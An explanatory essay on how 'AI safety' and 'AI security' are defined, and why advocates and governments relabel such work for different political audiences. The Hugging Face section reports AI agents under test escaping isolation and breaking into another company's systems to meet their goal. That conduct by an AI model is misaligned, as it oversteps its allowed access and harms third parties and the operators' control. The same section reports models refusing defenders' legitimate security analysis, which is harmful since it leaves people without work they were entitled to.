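# Calling AI Safety "AI Security": Why Advocates Change the Name for Different Political Audiences, and What the Change Costs

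## What "safety", "security" and "ethics" mean when people talk about AI

AI safety is the usual name for work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2025, two governments dropped that name from the public bodies they had founded to do this work. In February, the British AI Safety Institute, which tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI under both names). In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute's American counterpart would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some campaigners and researchers who work on the dangers of AI now also describe their work as "AI security", mainly because "AI safety" had come to sound partisan to American conservatives.

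How much the change of name matters depends on what the words mean, and people define them differently. "AI safety" commonly covers harm from accidents, from people using AI for bad purposes, and from systems that act against their makers' intentions. The worst form of this last kind is loss of control, in which operators cannot reliably correct or stop the system. Some people also count bias and other social harms as safety problems. Others put these under "AI ethics", which covers work on fairness, discrimination, privacy, accountability and related harms of AI in use.

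"AI security" is in a worse state, because it has three senses:

- Protecting AI systems from attack, for instance from thieves who want a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from saboteurs who tamper with its training data. Cybersecurity engineers usually mean this.
- Protecting a country from threats that AI creates or enlarges, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Ministers and defence officials usually mean this.
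- AI safety under another name. Advocates who have switched labels mean this.

A call for "more AI security" could mean better locks on data centres, a defence programme, or research on keeping AI systems under human control.

The British government has used two of these senses for one institution. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined AI security as protecting AI models and systems from malicious attack. It defined AI safety far more widely, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental", whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Fifteen months later Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee to explain why "Safety" in the institute's name had become "Security". He used "security" to mean serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons,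 cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Under the 2023 definitions, nearly all of those are safety problems, and a reader relying on those definitions would have expected the renamed institute to focus on protecting AI models from attack. Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit, but he included the possibility that risks may come "from the models themselves", which is much of what people who worry about loss of control have in mind.

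### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers separated safety from security long before anyone applied the words to AI. Safety engineering starts from hazards. *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") (Zhao, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A safety engineer lists the ways a machine can fail, estimates how often each failure will happen, and reduces the risk to a tolerable level. Security engineering starts from an adversary who wants something and learns from failed attempts. A security engineer lists what is worth stealing or breaking, who might try, and which weaknesses they could exploit.

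If a failure would lose £1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected loss is £1,000. If an attacker can trigger the same failure at will, the expected loss is the whole £1 billion. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make this point to explain why safety work can rely on statistics from past accidents while security work tends to plan for the worst case. The nuclear industry even had separate negotiations and treaties for accidents and for malicious acts, though the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the safety and security communities would benefit from working together more.

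Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply the distinction to AI and base it on whether harm is intended. They call an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They call it secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

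In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the text. If noise garbles the message, Bob's calculation no longer matches *S*, so he knows something went wrong. The checksum is no use against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k*, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), because Eve cannot produce a valid one without the key. The damage to the message may be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ because Eve's changes are deliberate.

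The scheme is clear except when it is applied to misuse, which Lin and colleagues divide between safety and security. They count it as a safety failure when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice to a trusting user, and as a security failure when a hostile user tricks it into writing malicious code. But if someone asks a model with no safeguards for help with a poison and gets it, the harm is intended, so it is not an accident, and nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. The case fits neither formal definition, even though Lin and colleagues elsewhere assign deliberate misuse to security. Nor is it an unusual concern, since help with weapons comes first on Kyle's list.

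Loss of control is easier to classify in Lin and colleagues' scheme, which puts misaligned objectives, human oversight and threats to humanity's existence under safety. This is awkward for an advocate who has switched to "AI security", because a listener who learned the terms from definitions like these will take it to mean a field that excludes the danger the advocate may care about most.

### Which field contains the other

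Part of the confusion is historical. Qi and colleagues found that research on AI safety and AI security "developed somewhat separately", with different objectives and different assumptions about where problems come from. American funding was divided in the same way. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on such defences through a separate programme.

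The two ways of thinking led to disagreement over "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot past its trained refusals. Some critics thought the concern was overblown because the bomb-making advice that a jailbroken model gives is naive and impractical. To a security researcher, a jailbreak is a failure whatever the quality of the advice, because an attacker broke a guardrail that was supposed to hold. Qi and colleagues accept that both can be right, since the training that produces refusals reduces accidental harm but fails against determined attackers.

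Researchers also disagree about which field is larger. Qi and colleagues point to an influential 2016 paper by Amodei and others that centred AI safety on accidents and treated security as closely related. A 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others placed many security problems inside safety. Joseph Thacker, writing from the security side in 2023, made safety a part of security. These differences can cause misunderstandings about regulation. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation, assuming it includes security, and policymakers who know the narrower meaning from other industries and write rules for accidents only. An advocate can also ask for "AI security", meaning everything, and an official can take it as a request for cybersecurity standards.

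Writers also differ on where ethics belongs. The networking company Cisco acknowledges in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the terms "remain inconsistently defined", and it includes fair and ethical behaviour in AI safety. Lin and colleagues also treat bias as part of safety. When the British and American governments began to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter, experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) warned that a narrow definition might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. In his letter, dated four days before the article, Kyle had already assigned responsibility for bias to other parts of his department.

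Specialists in AI security have not agreed on what the term means. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. It reports that "AI security" can refer to protecting AI systems from cyber threats or to the national security implications of advanced AI, and that the meanings of "alignment", "control" and "trustworthiness" vary just as much. The experts' scores ranked a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so they seem to have regarded it as an inexpensive way to address a real but secondary problem. Gekker and colleagues sensibly caution that some disputes over words are disputes over substance, which a glossary will not resolve.

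Their own broad definition covers the protection of model weights, whether models make cyberattacks more likely, and the use of information-security techniques "to contain and control potentially malicious AI agents". (An agent is an AI program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision.) Including that last item moves part of the loss-of-control problem from safety into security. Four authors disclose ties to companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring. Such companies could benefit from a wide definition of the field, but this one also fits the way agents have begun to behave.

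Set side by side, the definitions sort the same harms quite differently:

| Harm | UK government, 2023 | Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Kyle, 2025 | Gekker and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system fails by accident | Safety | Safety | Not named | Not named |
| A criminal uses a system to do harm | Safety | Security | Security | Security, for cyberattacks |
| A system escapes its operators' control | Safety | Safety | Security | Security, for the containment of agents |
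| A system treats some groups unfairly | Safety | Safety | Outside the institute's remit | Not named |
| A thief steals a model | Security | Security | Not named | Security |

### Languages with one word for both

Much of this trouble is peculiar to English. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), an American advocacy group's comment on the British renaming, describes English as one of the few languages that separate the two words. "Few" may be too strong, but German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* each cover both. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, opens with the example of the British institute, which kept its initials when it changed "Safety" to "Security". Chinese engineers customarily translate both words as *anquan*, which would make the institute's old and new names identical. A Chinese official who found "AI safety"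 politically awkward could not avoid it by switching to "AI security".

Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, but they have to infer it from context each time, and some technical phrases no longer express it. "Safety-security co-assurance", the joint checking of a system for both kinds of problem, becomes "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance". Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. That claim fails if an attacker can install a false software update. If the paperwork calls both matters *anquan* problems, reviewers may check the list of hazards without asking how the car verifies its updates.

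Zhao proposes using *anbao*, a word with overtones of guarding, for "security" in new technical writing, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards unchanged. Zhao argues that the current usage harms reviewers but does not measure the harm. Still, the example shows that the choice of word in English is not wholly a matter of taste, because a speaker who uses "security" for everything deliberately gives up a distinction that Zhao wants Chinese to acquire.

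### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 was hard to fit into any of these definitions. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". Agents running on those models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had ordered the attack. The agents were pursuing the goal the test had set them, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

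This was plainly a security breach for Hugging Face, which needed the same defences it would have needed against a human intruder. By the test of Lin and colleagues, it was also a safety failure for OpenAI, because the company's own system had harmed an institution that nobody at the company meant to harm. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" rather than a safety failure, while Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded by calling for mandatory safety testing.

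Intent is a poor way to tell safety from security here, because the only party that targeted Hugging Face was a machine. A distinction that Zhao takes from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby works better. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to a system. The break-in is a safety failure if the system is OpenAI's agents, and a security failure if the system is Hugging Face's servers. Both descriptions are correct, but they imply different fixes, either better containment at OpenAI or stronger defences at Hugging Face.

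During the clean-up, Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, because leading American models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the data. Safeguards against misuse, which the British government would have counted as AI safety in 2023, had hindered a security team.

Whether the incident was also a loss of control depends on how strictly one defines the phrase. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who thinks the agent cheated but did not go rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." That is a fair objection to calling the incident a rebellion, but it doesn't settle whether the operators lost control. People chose the agent's goal but not its method, and an agent that breaks into a third party's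 systems to do well on a test is acting against its operators' intentions on any ordinary reading.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition of loss of control, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition to reserve the term for catastrophic cases. The break-in does not meet it, because Hugging Face contained the attack. It was a brief and limited instance of loss of control in the looser sense, in which operators cannot reliably stop a system that acts against their intentions.

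## How "safety" became a partisan word in the United States

In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI, which led to the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for its work in the physical sciences. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the institute's early remit covered both testing AI models for safety and writing guidelines on authenticating content and detecting AI-made fakes.

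The institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, the members' research agreement encouraged them to identify and address discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly over gender, race, age and economic inequality. NIST was also drafting guidance on the misuse of "dual-use" models, which are powerful enough to have both military and civilian uses. Together, these documents covered racial bias, faked photographs and dangerous weapons as parts of one subject, under the words "safe" and "trustworthy".

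Specialists seldom saw AI ethics and AI safety as one subject. Many AI ethics researchers thought that talk of human extinction drew money and attention away from people whom AI systems were already harming. Biased software was a real problem to many AI safety researchers, but they thought it far smaller than losing control of very capable systems. The two groups competed for funding and influence in government, and some of their members disliked each other.

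David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was a founding research director at UK AISI, says that ethics people took safety people for allies of the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, while accelerationists took them for allies of the ethics people. He attributes part of the confusion to the safety side's choice of name. In his account, people who worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make the worry respectable, because the phrase also covered ordinary engineering problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The broad name brought in allies but made it hard for outsiders to tell which concerns belonged to the field.

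### Cruz's case against the institute

In July 2024 the Republican Party's new platform, quoted by MeriTalk, promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Later that month the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young that would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. Without such a law, a new president could abolish the institute as easily as Biden had created it.

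Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, tried to stop the bill. He filed dozens of amendments, Axios (2024) reported the day before the committee met. One would have replaced the whole text with a ten-year moratorium on AI rules of the kind found in Biden's order. Another would have deleted the provision establishing the institute, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Cruz also tried to rescind Biden's order and lost 14 to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024).

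An amendment on ethics did pass. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) calls it the "no woke AI" amendment and describes it as a ban on federal requirements that AI policies promote critical race theory. The wording given by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, goes further and would require the President to prohibit any agency from issuing rules or guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way".

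The committee then approved the bill on a voice vote. The bill would both protect the AI Safety Institute and forbid equity guidance, so its approval is evidence against the idea that Republicans as a group could not tell safety from progressive politics. Two more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, had joined Young as sponsors.

Cruz made no such separation. He told the committee that the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and big technology companies. In his prepared remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he mocked a bureaucracy that would supposedly stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change and annihilating the human race. The joke depends on putting extinction at the end of a list of progressive causes, so that a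 listener who already distrusts the first three items will distrust the fourth.

The argument behind the joke was about what economists call regulatory capture, and had little to do with progressive politics. Cruz claimed that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and applaud when the government adopts them. He argued that these rules burden smaller competitors and protect the companies that asked for them. He added that such capture would help China, and that the existential dangers were "all theoretical". Some AI ethics researchers, who share almost none of his politics, had also accused the companies of using talk of extinction to advertise how powerful their products were.

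Cruz did accept that a few AI risks were worth guarding against now. His two examples were cybersecurity vulnerabilities and fake sexual images of real people.

### Letters about nonprofits

Cruz developed the link between safety and censorship in two letters about nonprofit organisations. Late in 2024 he asked the Attorney General to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* reproduces much of the letter. Cruz wrote that the Centre claimed to address risks from AI but "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing its mention of unemployment and inequality. He argued that European governments had used technology laws to punish Elon Musk's company X for not removing alleged misinformation, and that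 America would import Europe's censorship if it copied Europe's AI policies.

This is weak evidence about the Centre. Cruz objected in most detail to a conference on safety frameworks for the most advanced models, which the Centre was holding with UK AISI, and to the Centre's influence on NIST's guidance about misuse. Neither has much to do with inequality or with what people may post on X. His worry about speech did apply to European social media law, but he gave no example of an AI safety framework that restricted anyone's speech.

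Cruz had a stronger case in 2025, when he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit. The Forum had received federal grants to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI" and had joined the safety institute's consortium. In a letter quoted in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz put "safety" in quotation marks and accused the group of helping Biden's officials build a framework for policing speech. The Forum had advertised its work on bias and discrimination as support for Biden's AI order. This time, the association between "safety" and progressive policy came partly from the Forum's own documents, though policing speech was Cruz's interpretation of them.

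The Forum had also changed its wording after Trump took office. The headline of a 2024 press release about its grants had mentioned Biden's executive order. Cruz noticed that the Forum had replaced that mention with "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" and had removed references to equity. He called the edit "Orwellian" and asked whether the group was rebranding its old programme.

Having "security" in its name did not protect the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from the same charge. Congress had created the agency with support from both parties to protect national security. According to another Senate Commerce Committee document, the Biden administration had turned it into "an unaccountable censorship agency", and officials hostile to free speech were now turning to AI. Republicans had lost trust in the agency because of its work on election misinformation.

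In December 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee made a similar case in a staff report on AI and free speech. The report presented the Biden administration's efforts on AI bias and misinformation as pressure on private developers to suppress lawful speech, continuing what Republicans believed had happened on social media.

The day before, a bipartisan House task force had published a very different document. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the task force with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Their report ran to 253 pages and made 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed it for recognising the risks of discrimination and bias in AI systems. A Republican could still endorse a report that discussed AI bias, at least when it also covered many other subjects.

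### Republicans who offered a different name

In November 2024, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said that many Republicans had been "turned off" from the AI safety movement because they saw it as "a progressive cultural cause" or as another attempt at censorship by big technology companies (Bloomberg Government, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024). He still expected the politics of a Republican administration to allow focused work on the most serious AI risks, which he thought Democratic rule did not.

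His reasoning fits the evidence from Congress. If conservatives objected mainly to the other causes associated with "safety", they might accept tests for dangerous abilities once a Republican government ran them without equity goals. Ball also noted that many Republicans liked NIST. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told Bloomberg Government that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services to the rest of government.

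Some Republicans had already looked for a less contentious name. In September 2024, before the election, Obernolte introduced a bill to create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), left "safety" out of the centre's name but used the word throughout the rest of the text. The centre was to advance the measurement of AI "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" and assess "demonstrable safety risks" from both use and misuse. The bill gave it no regulatory power and authorised $10 million for its first year.

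AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) counts eight Democrats and three Republicans as co-sponsors of the bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Policy among its supporters. The committee approved the bill two days after it was introduced. People who cared about the institute's survival were evidently willing to drop "safety" from its name.

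Neither bill became law. Young said he would reintroduce his bill in the next Congress even if that meant changing the institute's name. But Axios reported in early 2025 that he was waiting for the new administration to declare its plans, and that Obernolte had not reintroduced his. Cruz had killed Young's bill the year before, arguing that it would help the Biden administration over-regulate AI. A spokesman for Cruz and the committee's Republicans now said they viewed the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'"

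Young was offering to change the label, but this complaint was about the premise that advanced AI is dangerous. An official who believes that "safety" is a cover for diversity policy may relax if the institute stops working on bias and changes its name, but one who believes that advanced AI is not especially dangerous has no reason to want the institute under any name. Republicans commonly expressed both beliefs in 2024 and 2025, often in the same speech, but accounts of how "safety" became toxic tend to mention only the one about diversity policy.

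### Vance in Paris

JD Vance gave the new administration's view of the word in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after he became vice president. He was addressing the third in a series of international summits that Britain had begun in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the other leaders that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Later in the speech he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, a line that The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* put at the top of its coverage.

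Vance complained mostly that concern for safety made governments timid. He said that conferences on new technology were "too risk averse", and that restricting AI would benefit established companies and paralyse a promising industry. He raised political bias separately, as the third of his four main points, saying that American AI must stay "free from ideological bias" and that nobody should turn it into a tool for censorship. He then criticised Europe's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for policing "so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be safe for children, but thought this was quite different from keeping adults from an opinion that a government considers misinformation.

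Vance dismissed "safety" in his opening minute and spent much of what followed on regulation, bias and speech. He never said that AI safety was a form of censorship, but a listener could easily connect the two. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, written from a free-market position, combined these themes when it praised him for rejecting European regulation as both "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting".

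In the same speech, Vance made a strong commitment to security and spoke at length about dangers from AI, but only those that came from foreign governments. He said that foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, monitor people and censor speech, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. He promised that the administration would "block such efforts full stop" (Grabien clip transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

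### The research agreement and the order on "woke" AI

In early March 2025, NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a new version of their research agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped work on authenticating content, tracking where it came from and labelling synthetic material. The new agreement instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

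The edit followed a January 2025 executive order in which Trump called for AI free of "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the instruction had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. Biometric Update describes the new agreement as an order to remove all references to the three terms from the scientists' objectives. The WIRED account is narrower because it concerns the expertise that the agreement asked for. A scientist who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities could still do so after the phrase was removed.

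Even on the narrower account, the agreement shows the conflation more plainly than Vance's speech did. "AI fairness" refers to discrimination, while "AI safety" includes catastrophe. An administration that objected only to equity policy could have deleted the first term and kept the second, but NIST deleted both. The institute that ran the consortium still had "Safety" in its own name at the time and did not become CAISI until June.

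On 23 July 2025, Trump addressed bias again in an executive order on which AI models federal agencies may buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers can build into AI models. Agencies were to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The text in the Federal Register (2025) gives examples of bias. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Another asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

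The order is narrower than its title suggests. It covers government purchases and says that Washington should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold privately. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs, and the guidance for carrying out the order may make exceptions for national security systems.

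The order borrows language from people who worry about AI catastrophe. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* quotes its claim that DEI poses "an existential threat to reliable AI". An AI safety researcher could also use the nuclear example, since a model that will not break a rule of etiquette to prevent a nuclear war has its priorities badly wrong. Trump and such a researcher would agree that developers can train bad values into a model, but they would differ widely on which values are bad.

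WBHM also reported that the White House planned to revise the federal guidelines for AI safety by removing references to DEI, climate change and misinformation, subjects that Republicans disliked. This plan was more selective than the change in March, which removed the word "safety" itself from the consortium agreement.

The administration also still objected to work on existential risk. The day after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, criticised the Biden administration for using a safety institute at NIST, the standards agency, to run "x-risk evals", which test for threats to humanity's existence. He thought the government had gone wrong and that NIST should return to standards and measurement. He was objecting even to AI safety in the narrow sense that many of its researchers prefer, which excludes bias and misinformation.

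### Was the conflation a weapon?

Krueger thinks the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry used the confusion of "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss widely shared worries, including those about unemployment, autonomous weapons and human extinction. A politician who can make an audience hear "safety" as "censorship" does not have to answer the argument that a very capable system might escape its operators' control.

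Cruz's letter about the Centre for the Governance of AI is the best support for this charge. His office knew enough about the Centre to cite the NIST guidance on misuse by its title and describe the conference on severe risks, yet it still presented the group as a means of advancing left-wing social policy. It is hard to blame confusing vocabulary for that. The March agreement is weaker evidence, since an official told to remove Biden-era language might have deleted all three phrases without thinking much about the difference.

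But critics had some basis for the link. Krueger concedes that racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. The model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements probably did so because its developers had trained it to avoid racist output, which AI companies commonly treated as part of safety. Conservatives who encountered "safety" mainly through a chatbot's refusals had reason to think it was political. Biden's officials reinforced that impression by asking one consortium to work on both fairness and safety.

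Krueger adds that later studies found language models to be biased against conservatives, which would make bias a concern for both parties. Trump's order seems to support him. It was meant to get developers to measure and correct political slant in AI models, which is the kind of work AI ethics researchers do, though on behalf of a different group. Krueger is also unsure how well the partisan attack on "safety" has worked, beyond prompting some people to rebrand their work as "AI security".

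### The words in 2026

That rebranding had reached the House of Representatives by summer 2026. On 18 June Obernolte introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a successor to his 2024 bill, with one Democrat and three Republicans as co-sponsors. The House Science Committee's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The committee advanced the bill the following week, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

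Obernolte's 2024 bill dropped "safety" from the centre's name but kept the word throughout the text. His 2026 substitute does not use it at all. Under the substitute, the centre would measure "national security risks and economic security risks", study defences against model theft and jailbreaks, and test models for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters did not update all the wording, and the entry for the table of contents still calls the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

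Some of the older concerns came back through amendments. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed having the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems work on improving AI. Many safety researchers regard such research as a likely route to losing control of AI. According to a House Science Committee record, members agreed to the proposal by voice vote, adding it to a bill with "Security" in its title.

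Members of Congress still use the word, too. Another House bill, reproduced on the site Bill Sponsor, would make CAISI permanent under its present name and have it evaluate the "security, and safety" of AI systems, almost the same phrase Obernolte used in 2024.

The White House has since adopted a different term. On 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" that day. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, measures that people who work on AI safety could have proposed under their own label. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The term "super intelligence" names the technology without specifying whether the danger is an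 accident, an enemy or the system itself. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests more about how the administration sees the danger.

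## The case for saying "security"

Advocates give several independent reasons for switching to "security". Some want to avoid a prejudice against the word "safety". Others think governments act more readily on threats than on moral appeals, and still others want help from people who have spent their careers thinking about attackers. The word is also accurate for much of what AI safety organisations do, which is security work by anyone's definition.

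### Getting past the first minute

A congressional aide who associates "AI safety" with censorship may stop listening before a visitor mentions biological weapons, and so never consider the proposal. The same proposal has a better chance of a hearing if the visitor calls it "AI security". Chris Sestito, who runs HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI models, told Axios in February 2025 that he feared people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as in the debate over social media. He added that AI safety also covers keeping nuclear secrets out of models, which is not a particularly progressive cause.

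Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) found that, after Vance's speech in Paris, several safety groups were already describing their work in terms the new administration might like. Varun Krovi, who ran the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, kept the word "safety" when he said that export controls on chips and support for American chip factories would improve "AI safety and security" and fit the administration's commitment to innovation. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute still spoke of preventing catastrophes, but also of "strategic advantage over China."

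The most detailed account of this approach came from AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Its staff published *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) in November 2024, after Trump's election. They had spent months talking to representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. They thought few others were doing so, because more than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists they had surveyed described themselves as something other than conservative. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has long funded AI safety work.)

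The AE Studio team began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model, and made specific requests only after lawmakers had absorbed these. Examples of security holes at the leading AI companies, and of China's theft of intellectual property, "particularly drove home the urgency of the situation". The lawmakers then started to suggest remedies themselves, including Pentagon planning for AI as capable as people. They also liked the idea of an alignment research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, especially when the team connected it with national security and American technological supremacy. Over those months the team's main message became that conservatives needed to lead on alignment. Writing about competition with China, the team added that an unaligned AI system would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would.

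This testimony is encouraging, but the post doesn't name the lawmakers, count them or compare this pitch with an ordinary safety pitch. AE Studio also does the kind of research it was asking Congress to support, as the post acknowledges.

The details support new reasons and new messengers better than they support a new label. One remedy the lawmakers suggested was more money for the US AI Safety Institute, so its name can't have put them off much. The team went on saying "alignment" and "AI safety". It wanted "more genuine conservatives" to make the case and warned others against feigning allegiance, and merely changing a word doesn't follow that advice. It also admitted that many of its ideas were more plausible if alignment turned out to make AI systems more capable, since it expected Republicans to reject any safety measure that made American models worse. Alignment may not have that effect,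 and changing its name has no bearing on whether it does.

Other advocates accepted a new name without much enthusiasm. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded to the British renaming by saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". The Center for AI Policy told American policymakers that copying Britain would be fine, as long as the US institute went on studying technical faults in AI systems as well as misuse. On this view, advocates lose little by giving up the old name, but doing so is only worthwhile if somebody checks afterwards that the work has continued.

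Calling extinction from AI a security issue will not persuade people who dismiss the risk itself. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, for example, welcomed the Paris summit as an opportunity to marginalise "the so-called existential risks of AI" for good.

### A duty no government disputes

Governments disagree about whether to regulate AI, but all of them accept that they must protect their countries from attack. *It should have been the Paris AI Security Summit* (2025), a polemical essay about the meeting at which Vance dismissed AI safety, builds its case on this. Its author summarised the case in a comment under a post by Leicht, an AI policy writer who doubts that a new name can rescue an old programme. In the comment, the question for AI safety is "What harm might we do to others?", and the question for AI security is "What harm might be done to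 us?" The author calls the first a moral argument and the second a strategic one, and thinks that "in the age of realism" only the second will get states to cooperate.

Advocates who appeal to safety are asking a government to restrain its own companies, partly for the benefit of foreigners, and the government may suspect that its rivals will not do the same. If they appeal to security instead, they are asking it to protect its own people, which it already wants to do. The essay applies this argument to loss of control as well as to hackers and terrorists. If an advanced AI system may slip out of human control, it is "a potential adversary in its own right", and states have a selfish reason to cooperate against it.

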